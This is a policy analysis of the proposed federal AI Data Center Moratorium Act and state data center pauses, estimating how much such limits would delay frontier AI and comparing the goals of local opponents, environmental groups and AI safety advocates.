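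### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill says

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) opens with warnings about AI. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. It also quotes a call by Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Only one of the bill's findings concerns a data center's use of electricity, at Meta's site in Louisiana.

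A site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and its design either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools the hardware with liquid.

Nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

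- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise anyone's bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities affected can approve or reject them;
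- data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs.

The new legislation would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Until then, the Energy Department would publish a report every three months on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and agreements with utilities. Congress could pass the reporting requirement without the moratorium, and the reports would give researchers much of the information they now have to guess.

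The bill also bans exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race toward mass unemployment or an AI "that destroys the planet".

### Does it catch ordinary cloud computing?

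Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill covers far more than frontier AI. Many cloud data centers, which store files and run websites and business software, have dense racks too. Here is how the bill's wording would apply to some hypothetical sites:

| Site | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW campus that trains AI models | Yes | It meets both tests |
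| 60 MW cloud site with 10-kilowatt racks, fans for cooling and no large AI models | No | Its racks and cooling fall outside the second test |
| The same cloud site with a few racks built for 25 kilowatts | Yes | It is over 20 MW and has racks above the limit |
| 30 MW supercomputer for weather forecasts, cooled with liquid | Yes | It is over 20 MW and uses liquid cooling |
| 5 MW site that runs a public chatbot | Probably | The bill doesn't define "at scale" |

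Purser is right about many modern cloud sites, though not about those with ordinary racks. Raising the limit to 50 kilowatts would exempt more cloud sites and still cover Nvidia's current AI racks, which draw over 100 kilowatts.

A definition based only on AI use would be more precise than a physical test but much harder to enforce. An inspector can measure a site's power and cooling fairly easily, but needs access to the company's software to find out what its chips are computing.

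### What would happen to existing sites?

Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could go on training and selling AI models. Construction already under way would have to stop, because the bill forbids work to "commence or proceed". The state pauses, by contrast, mostly let such projects continue.

The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so it's unclear whether the word covers replacing old chips with better ones, which AI companies do regularly. If it doesn't, they could greatly increase their computing power inside the buildings they already have. If it does, their existing sites would slowly fall behind, and a company might have to argue with the government over whether it could replace a broken server with a newer model.

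Read literally, the ban would also keep sites from making some changes that neighbors want, such as installing quieter fans, cooling that uses less water or pollution controls on their gas turbines. The sponsors surely didn't intend this, and an exemption would be easy to write.

Enforcement would also be weak. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines for a company that keeps building.

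### Can Congress meet the conditions?

Some of the conditions are achievable. Congress could ban subsidies and give communities a veto with a few pages of legislation. Keeping household bills from rising is harder but possible if data centers pay for new power supply and grid upgrades.

The climate condition is much stricter. Almost any large building does some harm to the environment, and a data center that runs on gas adds to climate change. If Congress took the wording seriously, each site would need its own new clean power, which could take years. Preventing all job losses from AI is also impossible, but the bill asks only for policies with that aim.

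The condition that AI products be approved is the closest to what AI safety advocates want, but it has two gaps. First, the moratorium could end as soon as Congress created a review process, before any model had passed it. The lasting benefit would come from the process, so its quality would matter more than the length of the pause. Second, the review covers products before their release, but companies also use their newest models internally. A company could train a dangerous model and use it for AI research without asking for approval.

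The list of conditions has less legal force than it seems to, because one Congress can't bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law, even if none of the conditions had been met. But the moratorium would change what happens if Congress can't agree on AI laws. Companies would no longer be able to keep building in the meantime, as they can now, so they would have a strong reason to accept a deal.

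### Purser's case against the bill, and a reply

Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but thinks the bill would not achieve its goal. Data centers need only land, power, cooling, fiber and chips, and most of these are available in many countries. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The United States would also lose its influence over sites that moved abroad.

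The comparison with Singapore fits a single state better than the whole country. Singapore is small and has large neighbors, whereas the United States accounts for about 40 percent of the electricity that data centers use worldwide. Purser says capacity in the Middle East should grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. That increase of 2.3 GW is small compared with the 56.7 GW under construction in the United States, so other countries could not quickly replace what a national moratorium stopped.

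The export ban is meant to close this gap. Purser agrees that the United States has real influence over advanced chips but objects to the terms. To buy the chips, a country would need laws comparable to the American ones, including those on union jobs and subsidies, which have nothing to do with whether AI is safe. Hardly any country would qualify at first, so the ban would affect close allies as well as China. It could also push other countries to develop their own chips sooner. An export ban with only the safety condition would be easier to defend and could serve as the basis for an international agreement.

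More broadly, Purser complains that the bill ties too many problems together, which makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. Purser would rather Congress protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund a safety institute that can require tests of frontier models.

A commenter on the essay defended the bill as coalition building, arguing that people who worry about jobs or the environment may listen to warnings about AI if the same bill takes their own concerns seriously. The commenter compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites property developers with socialists who want lower rents. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a similar advantage, in that local opponents would get a break from construction and advocates of AI safety, child protection and labor rights would gain bargaining power.

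This reply is persuasive for a bill that nobody expects to pass, but less so for an actual law, because a coalition that agrees on a pause may still disagree about when to end it. Someone who mainly wants lower electricity bills might accept a deal with binding rates and no review of AI models.

### Who supports a moratorium, and who opposes it?

A national nurses' union and the AAUP, an association and union of university professors, have endorsed the federal bill. The AAUP's statement is mostly about jobs, democracy and the power of technology companies. Construction unions have more to lose from a moratorium. The head of New York's pipe trades association objected to that state's 12-month freeze because his members had trained for the work, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. He had no complaint about the rest of the New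 York bill. A guarantee of union jobs might therefore win over some unions once building resumed, but not during the pause.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has separately called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings. A few Republicans have shown some sympathy. Representative Nancy Mace has backed a moratorium in her state, South Carolina. Senator Josh Hawley, when asked about the Sanders proposal, said it was getting at "the real concern people have", which falls well short of support.

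Opponents usually cite competition with China. Trump says that moratoria threaten America's lead in AI, and John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, responded to New York's order with "China wins." In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, urged Congress to avoid a "misguided panic." This argument applies mainly to a national moratorium, since a data center that moves from New York to Ohio still adds to America's computing capacity.

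The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* also predicts lost jobs and tax revenue, and suggests that New Yorkers might face surcharges or worse versions of AI products. Lost tax revenue is a reasonable concern. The suggestion about AI products is doubtful, because a chatbot can answer someone in New York from a data center in another state.

### The industry's money and the fight over local limits

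In October 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). Companies had feared since July that New York's pause would encourage other Democratic states to add restrictions, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026).

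Elon Musk spent at least $474 million on Republican candidates in the midterms, including $224 million in Texas, according to a CNBC figure that Bickerton cites. Musk's AI company had been looking at sites in Texas for a data center as large as its two near Memphis combined. He had many reasons to support Republicans besides data centers, and Abbott lost despite the spending.

Bickerton also mentions a Newsweek analysis in which members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. That could easily be because Republicans, who tend to be more supportive of data centers, had a bad year.

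Two days after the election, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent, which Stock and Thornton attributed to fear of tighter regulation. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said its members would keep building, according to *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

The industry could also ask a higher level of government to override the limits. States can overrule towns, and several have done so to get more housing built. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they are unlikely to do the same for data centers, which are far less popular than homes. A state legislator who overruled a local ban would have to justify that to the people who had just voted for it.

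Congress could override state and local limits on data centers. It did something similar in 1996, when it restricted the reasons for which local governments could refuse cell towers. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to do this for data centers. So far, Trump has mostly relied on persuasion. In August he urged communities to welcome data centers for their jobs and tax revenue (St. George, 2026, *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing*), and after the election he said he would work with the states that want them. If he sticks to persuasion, reluctant states will keep their limits and lose projects to willing ones.

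### What are the federal bill's prospects?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a moratorium would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats have far fewer seats than that. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The Sanders bill had gained little support by July, even among Democrats. It will expire with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

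In March, one skilled forecaster told Understanding AI that the bill's chance of passing was "less than zero". The election has improved its chances of getting a hearing much more than its chances of becoming law. Pallone would normally become chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee in January. As chair, he would decide which bills the committee takes up, and he could hold hearings on a moratorium and make companies answer questions in public.

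Congress has had trouble passing even mild measures. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed in September, would only have required state regulators to consider charging data centers for the costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senate Democrats still blocked it on September 30, weeks before its Republican champion, Jon Husted, was up for election (Sivak and Merino, 2026, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*).

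With Husted gone and Democrats in charge, a stronger version of that bill is more likely than a moratorium. It could attract Republicans who hear about electricity prices from constituents, and Trump has endorsed making data centers pay their own way. Such a law would give many opponents much of what they have asked for, but it would not address the warnings of extinction at the start of Sanders's bill.

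## Would blocking data centers slow the most advanced AI?

Blocking a data center in one town would delay frontier AI by a few hours at most. A one-year ban in a single state would delay it by between minutes and a few weeks, and a national freeze could delay it by several months. The delay depends on whether the developer builds elsewhere, whether frontier companies are short of compute, and how much of their progress comes from better algorithms.

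### Do developers build refused projects somewhere else?

Companies can often build elsewhere when a community blocks a data center. Masley writes that the big AI companies mostly go somewhere else rather than fight local opposition, and that other counties usually compete for a data center that one county rejects. The project that crossed the state line from Memphis and Tract's second plan near Buckeye, Arizona, are examples. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens, and the trackers can't be used to measure it either, because Data Center Watch counts a new proposal in a different place as a separate project.

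Asterisk gives Singapore's pause on new data centers from 2019 to 2022 as an example of relocation. Companies did build in neighboring countries during the pause, but demand was rising across Southeast Asia anyway, and they might have built some of those sites even if Singapore had stayed open. To measure relocation, someone would have to compare what companies built in those countries with what they would have built there without the pause.

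When New York paused permits in July 2026, trade groups predicted that the investment would go to Virginia, Texas and Georgia, according to Forkast. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* also argues that if one state won't build data centers, another will. The trade groups' prediction was safe in July but less so by December. By then, Texas had imposed and lifted its own pause, and the next governors of Texas and Georgia had both promised new ones. Developers still have plenty of other states, but relocating gets harder as more places refuse.

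Even a successful move takes time. Rezoning a new site can take one or two years, and the developer may have to join another queue for electricity. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A company developing many sites can absorb a delay at one of them more easily than a company that depends on a single campus.

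### Have opponents blocked a frontier training site?

Masley estimates that companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and knows of no case in which opponents have blocked one. Companies seldom reveal which site trained which model, so the table lists only some of the most likely sites. Its figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match each site's computing power.

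| Campus | Who uses it | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | About 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Running |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Anthropic, which rents it from xAI | About 300,000 | Running |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, with part rented to Anthropic | xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million | Running, with a lawsuit over its gas turbines |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 875 acres | Running |
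| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | About 2,263 MW expected in 2028 | Expanding |

Many of these campuses have few neighbors who oppose them. Memphis is the exception, but the lawsuit there is unlikely to close the data center.

Masley concludes that the opposition mostly affects inference, so it would make AI slower and more expensive for users without affecting training. However, companies can use many of the same chips for either purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that normally uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable. The company could slow that work by cutting its share to 20 percent and using 51 percent to serve customers.

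Companies can also switch chips from research to inference. A company that can't build a new inference site could do this to serve its customers, or it could keep the research going and raise prices. It probably wouldn't sacrifice customers for long, because their payments help fund the research. Frontier development would therefore lose some computing power even if every blocked project was meant for inference.

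### How long would a one-year ban in one state delay AI?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley reports this estimate without the calculation behind it, but says its main assumption is that companies would build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. A simple formula gives a similar answer.

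Suppose frontier companies' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a ban removes a share *f* of what they would have had. The delay is the time they need to grow back to where they would have been:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

If *f* is 0.15 percent and *g* is 4, the delay is 0.0015 divided by 1.386, or about 0.0011 years (nine and a half hours).

Narayanan's range would therefore correspond to a loss of about 0.08 to 0.16 percent of compute. In the United States, 0.15 percent of the capacity under construction is about 85 MW, less than one hyperscale data center. The estimate is reasonable for a state where companies build little, but much too low for Texas, which has about 23 percent of the country's planned capacity.

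By a rough estimate, a complete stop to new data centers in Texas would remove about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of one year (0.23 × 0.54 × 0.75), a delay of nearly four weeks. This assumes that compute grows fourfold during the year, so three-quarters of the year-end total is new. It also assumes that the United States gets 54 percent of new compute, the same as its share of the world's hyperscale data centers, according to the Washington Examiner. Stopping everything in the nine states whose governors have promised or imposed pauses would remove about 17 percent.

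Relocation reduces these delays a lot:

| Share of compute blocked | Nothing rebuilt elsewhere | Half rebuilt in time | 90 percent rebuilt in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 9.5 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1% | 2.6 days | 1.3 days | 6 hours |
| 9% (Texas) | 25 days | 12 days | 2.4 days |
| 17% (nine states) | 7 weeks | 3 weeks | 4.5 days |

The figures for Texas and the nine states are probably too high even in the first column, because state pauses usually exempt projects already under construction. A ban on new permits might not reduce compute for a year or two, which would give companies time to find other sites.

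The growth factor, *g*, matters much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew about fourfold a year. The world's total compute only tripled in 2025. Using a *g* of 3 instead of 4 raises the 9.5 hours to 12.

### Are AI companies short of compute?

Losing a site slows a company only if it would have filled the site with chips, as it would have in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent, most likely because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

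But frontier companies can outbid other users. The five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies and to uses such as recommendation systems and biology. If opponents stop a data center, the frontier companies can rent space elsewhere at a higher price, and a user with less money goes without. The formula doesn't account for this because it assigns the whole loss to frontier companies.

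This cushion may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Within five years they would have about 80 percent. They would then have few other users left to outbid, so a blocked data center would set them back much more than it does today.

The effect also depends on whether companies are short of chips or of sites with the power to run them. If chips are scarce, those meant for a blocked site can go to another, and the world loses no compute. If power is scarce, as Masley and the Carnegie Endowment's model both suggest, the chips may go unused for a while.

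### How much progress comes from better algorithms?

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

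A training run of 10²⁶ calculations doesn't need a gigawatt campus. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at top speed. At an average of 40 percent of that speed, about 29,000 H100s could finish the run in 100 days. With cooling and the rest of their servers, they would draw up to 43 MW, which is below the 50 MW threshold in New York's pause. Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so one such run would have used less than 3 percent of its chips. The company needs the rest for experiments, failed attempts, other models and customers.

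To compare the two sources of progress, suppose that better algorithms let companies do the same work with one-sixth of the compute each year, while the compute itself grows fourfold. Together they make a company's "effective compute" grow 24-fold. Growth factors multiply, so the way to divide the credit is to use logarithms:

ln(4) / ln(24) = 1.386 / 3.178 = 0.44

More hardware accounts for about 44 percent of the gain and better algorithms for about 56 percent. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a little less to hardware, with perhaps 60 or 80 percent of progress coming from everything other than more training compute and data.

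If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, a company that lost 0.15 percent of its compute would be delayed by about 4 hours instead of 9.5.

Improving algorithms also takes compute, though, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI systems. In this model, a company that lost half of its research compute would still make software progress at 73 percent of its earlier speed.

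This question has become more important because AI now does some AI research. Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026; reported in AP 2026), which attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and that this strengthens the case for limiting such compute. Outsiders can't easily check who is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But AI that does research also needs chips, so a shortage of compute would slow the company whichever estimate is right.

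Some new algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If companies couldn't increase the size of their runs, they would gain less from such discoveries. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how AI companies probably measure progress.

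### What would a national freeze do?

The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop even half-built sites, so its effect would start almost immediately. The table shows how far behind schedule frontier companies would be after one year, estimated assuming *g* is 4 and algorithms improve sixfold.

| Assumption | Delay in hardware alone | Delay in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier compute is in the United States and none is added | 12 months | 5 months |
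| The same, but better chips in existing buildings raise compute by a third | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| Half of frontier compute is abroad and keeps growing fourfold | 4 months | 2 months |

The middle row is based on OpenAI's recent growth. Its power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so better chips raised computing power per watt by roughly a third a year. Whether companies could still make that gain would depend on how officials interpreted the bill's ban on "upgrading".

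The last column assumes that the freeze doesn't slow algorithmic progress, but in Tadepalli's model it would. If compute stayed level for a year instead of growing fourfold, algorithms would improve about 3.8-fold instead of sixfold, and the five months in the top row would become seven.

Under these assumptions, companies would still make about five months of ordinary progress during a one-year freeze, even in the case that slows them most. Koopman and Frazier's claim in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI" is therefore too strong. A longer freeze would have a larger effect, because companies would run out of gains they could make with the chips they had.

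### Would China catch up?

A pause in one state would delay American companies by hours or days if most of the data centers went to other states, which is far too little to affect the country's position against China. Politicians still often bring up competition with China when a state pauses construction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called New York's order "backwards," according to Bennett (2026), in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*.

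A national freeze could slow the most advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hostile governments can match frontier capabilities within months, partly because the main techniques for building AI are well known. If they are right, a delay of four to seven months could erase much of the American lead, although rivals who copy American models would also slow down a little.

The effect might be smaller mainly because chipmakers would look for other buyers if American companies had nowhere to install new chips. Export controls could keep China from buying them. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls could be good policy, but doubts that anything less would slow AI much. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest step that does much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

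American companies could also build abroad. The ITIF argues that the infrastructure for AI "will be built somewhere". If companies move it out of the country, American regulators can't inspect it as easily, and a later law limiting training may not apply to it. Masley raises this problem but isn't sure whether the move would be good or bad overall.

Companies cannot rely on building in other countries instead, though. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes how events in Maine and the United Arab Emirates, within about a month of each other, undercut the companies' plans. Tech Brew's *The data center alarm heard 'round the world* reports concern in nearly every part of the world about the costs of data centers, but also that the largest companies are still spending heavily.

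### Could it make AI harder to watch?

International agreements on AI usually depend on knowing where the large training runs happen. Masley considers it lucky that frontier models need a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat, since these are hard to hide. If opposition pushed companies toward many smaller buildings, inspectors would have more places to check.

Size limits could encourage companies to build several smaller data centers instead of one large one. Several Ohio towns ban only data centers that use more than 25 MW, and New York's pause starts at 50 MW, so a developer can avoid either rule by staying below the limit. Training a model across distant sites is harder than training it on one campus, but a company could easily use the smaller sites for inference and move its training to the larger sites it already has.

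Better algorithms are causing the same problem regardless of local opposition. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If 10²⁶ calculations are enough for a frontier model, there may be too many such clusters to monitor. A commenter points out that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

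IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic used to support 10²⁶ calculations as a starting point for domestic regulation, but since June has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

### Who would pay for scarcer compute?

Universities, startups and independent safety researchers would feel a shortage before OpenAI or Google did, because they have less money to bid for chips. Ordinary users might face higher prices or tighter limits. Masley worries that models would keep improving while the public had less chance to see what they can do. People who never use a capable model may find it harder to take warnings about future models seriously.

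A shortage could also leave fewer companies in the market. Safety advocates could see an advantage in that, since a government can supervise three companies more easily than thirty. But those three would have a great deal of power, which many advocates also fear.

### What happens when a pause ends?

A pause could produce a jump in capability when it ends. During a one-year freeze, researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and companies could buy land, arrange power and store chips. Suppose algorithms improved sixfold in that year while hardware stayed level, and companies then took six months to reach the level they would have reached without the freeze. Effective compute would grow about 20-fold in those six months, compared with about fivefold in an ordinary half-year.

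That is an extreme case, because companies would need eight times as much computing power in six months, and the Abilene campus took about two years to build. Chip makers would also have cut production if they had nowhere to sell their chips. A slower recovery is more likely, but it could still shrink the final delay toward zero and leave people less time to react to each new model.

A freeze is therefore more useful if governments or safety researchers use the time, for example to set up tests that a model must pass before companies train a larger one. The jump would also be smaller if the government let construction resume gradually.

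### Can many small delays add up?

The strongest objection to these small numbers is that the opposition extends beyond one state. Nearly 500 communities have passed or considered restrictions, and nine states may pause construction. Each new refusal leaves fewer good sites, so the share of projects that developers can rebuild in time should fall. In the nine-state example, the delay grows from 4.5 days to three weeks if developers can rebuild only half of the blocked capacity instead of 90 percent.

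Opposition can also slow growth without blocking any projects, by causing lawsuits, redesigns and months of waiting. If it reduced the growth of frontier compute from 4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, companies would be about three and a half months behind in hardware after three years. With algorithms improving at the usual rate, they would be about six weeks behind in effective compute. A small but lasting slowdown could therefore delay advanced AI more than a strict one-year ban in one state.

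There is some evidence that opposition slows data center construction. *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*, an article on the website Live in the Future, cites a Bernstein estimate that opposition has stalled 38 GW of planned capacity. That is about a tenth of what developers plan to build in the United States, though many of those plans are speculative. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, gives resistance and trouble getting electricity as reasons that many data centers due in 2026 will be late.

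But the overall figures for compute and spending don't yet show a slowdown. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold again that year, and total spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion. Masley also notes that AI companies spend little of their revenue fighting the backlash, which suggests it doesn't worry them much. That evidence has weakened since the fall, when OpenAI helped form a lobbying group against state bans and three other companies made their $1 billion offers.

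## Where do the aims of the movements agree and conflict?

Data center opponents, environmental groups and AI safety advocates could all support a national pause, more disclosure and tighter control of AI companies. But companies could keep training stronger models even if data center opponents won nearly everything they ask for, and safety advocates could win a treaty that leaves every data center in place.

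### What each movement asks for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed its statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) explains how governments could enforce limits on training. Residents and environmental groups mostly ask for other things.

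| Demand | Who asks for it | What would count as success | Would it constrain frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local control | Residents, town councils, the AI Now Institute | A community can refuse a project or set its terms | Hardly, while developers can build elsewhere |
| Lower bills | Ratepayers, consumer groups, politicians in both parties | Data centers pay all the costs they cause | Very little |
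| Clean power | NRDC, the Center for Biological Diversity | Each site runs on new carbon-free supply | Yes, where clean plants take years to build |
| Disclosure | All three movements, about different things | Companies publish what they build and use | No, but it would make later limits easier to enforce |
| National pause | Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace USA, some Democrats in Congress | Construction stops until Congress acts | Yes, probably by months |
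| Testing before release | AI safety advocates, Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez | The government can keep an unsafe model off the market | Yes, though companies could still use the model internally |
| Limits on frontier training | AI safety advocates | Nobody trains above a set size without approval | Yes, directly |
| International treaty | AI safety advocates | The United States, China and others enforce the same limits | Yes, and companies couldn't escape it by moving abroad |

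Under the proposed treaty, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to them. Inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A data center that only ran existing models could presumably stay open, so the noise would continue to affect its neighbors.

A national moratorium on data centers has the widest support of the demands that would slow frontier AI, but its supporters disagree about when it should end. In his office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Rep. Frank Pallone says he wants one until data centers no longer harm "air, water, and power bills." Congress could meet that condition without passing any law about AI models. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill also requires federal review of AI products, and his office presents the bill as a way to protect humanity.

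Even the bill's two sponsors emphasize different dangers. When Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, she began with immigration agents who use AI for surveillance and people who use it to make sexual deepfakes, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A review process designed for those harms might never test whether a model can escape human control.

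Some environmental groups would reject compromises that many residents would accept. In Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress*, the group's policy director, Mitch Jones, called the Ratepayer Protection Act a "false solution" that would do nothing about bills, water or pollution.

### What do they have in common?

All three movements distrust a few very rich companies. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the local fights against data centers as a nonpartisan movement against "Big Tech billionaires", one that includes conservative farmers in Michigan. Felix De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, is an organizer at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, De Simone said that climate campaigners had learned not to trust an industry's account of its own risks, and complained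 that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as the "good guys".

Both movements also want public consent. The organizer Astra Taylor argues in The New Republic's *Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy* that people are angry partly because companies build data centers without residents' knowledge and consent. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* similarly criticizes companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The movements differ on whose consent is needed, because a town can approve a data center but can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

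Disclosure is the easiest demand for the two movements to combine. In Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers*, Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch says residents are angry when they can't find out a project's water use, energy use or subsidies. AI safety advocates care more about how many chips a site has and what the company trains on them. The quarterly reports in the Sanders bill would cover water, energy, noise and jobs. If Congress added the number of chips and the size of the largest training run, the same reports could serve both groups.

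Companies might resist disclosure because it helps people organize. One person quoted in Tech Policy Press's *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* expects opponents to stop more projects as they find out about them.

Finally, the movements all think the law has fallen behind. Jones makes this argument for a pause in *Environmental groups call for a moratorium on data center construction* (Brady, 2025), and AI safety advocates say much the same about tests for dangerous models. But different committees and agencies would write the rules for electricity rates and for training runs, so work on one set wouldn't necessarily produce the other.

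Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they share the overall goal of limiting warming. AI's critics have not yet agreed on an overall goal.

### Is concentrated corporate power the greatest risk?

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today." Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support the local campaigns but worry that they focus on too small a part of the problem. AI companies want to capture the value of whole industries, such as law, medicine and teaching. These companies may prefer to fight over buildings, because they can lose many proposals and still win the ones that matter most.

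Schneier and Sanders think campaigns succeed mostly against early, speculative proposals that might have failed anyway. If so, the totals for blocked projects exaggerate how much power residents have over the largest companies. Schneier and Sanders's best example is Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000. Local officials voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead.

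They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and campaign finance rules to limit corporate influence. They also support "Public AI", meaning publicly controlled AI that doesn't have to earn a profit.

This argument gives data center opponents a reason to care about more than the buildings, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to AI safety advocates. Schneier and Sanders dismiss much of the political fight over "AI safety" as marketing. Groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary, but Schneier and Sanders think both companies profit from the idea that their products are extraordinarily powerful.

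Opponents of data centers are right to suspect AI companies' motives, but a company can profit from a warning about superintelligence that is true. Many people who give this warning also have no AI product to sell, and a company would be unlikely to seek a ban on developing superintelligence as a way to market its products.

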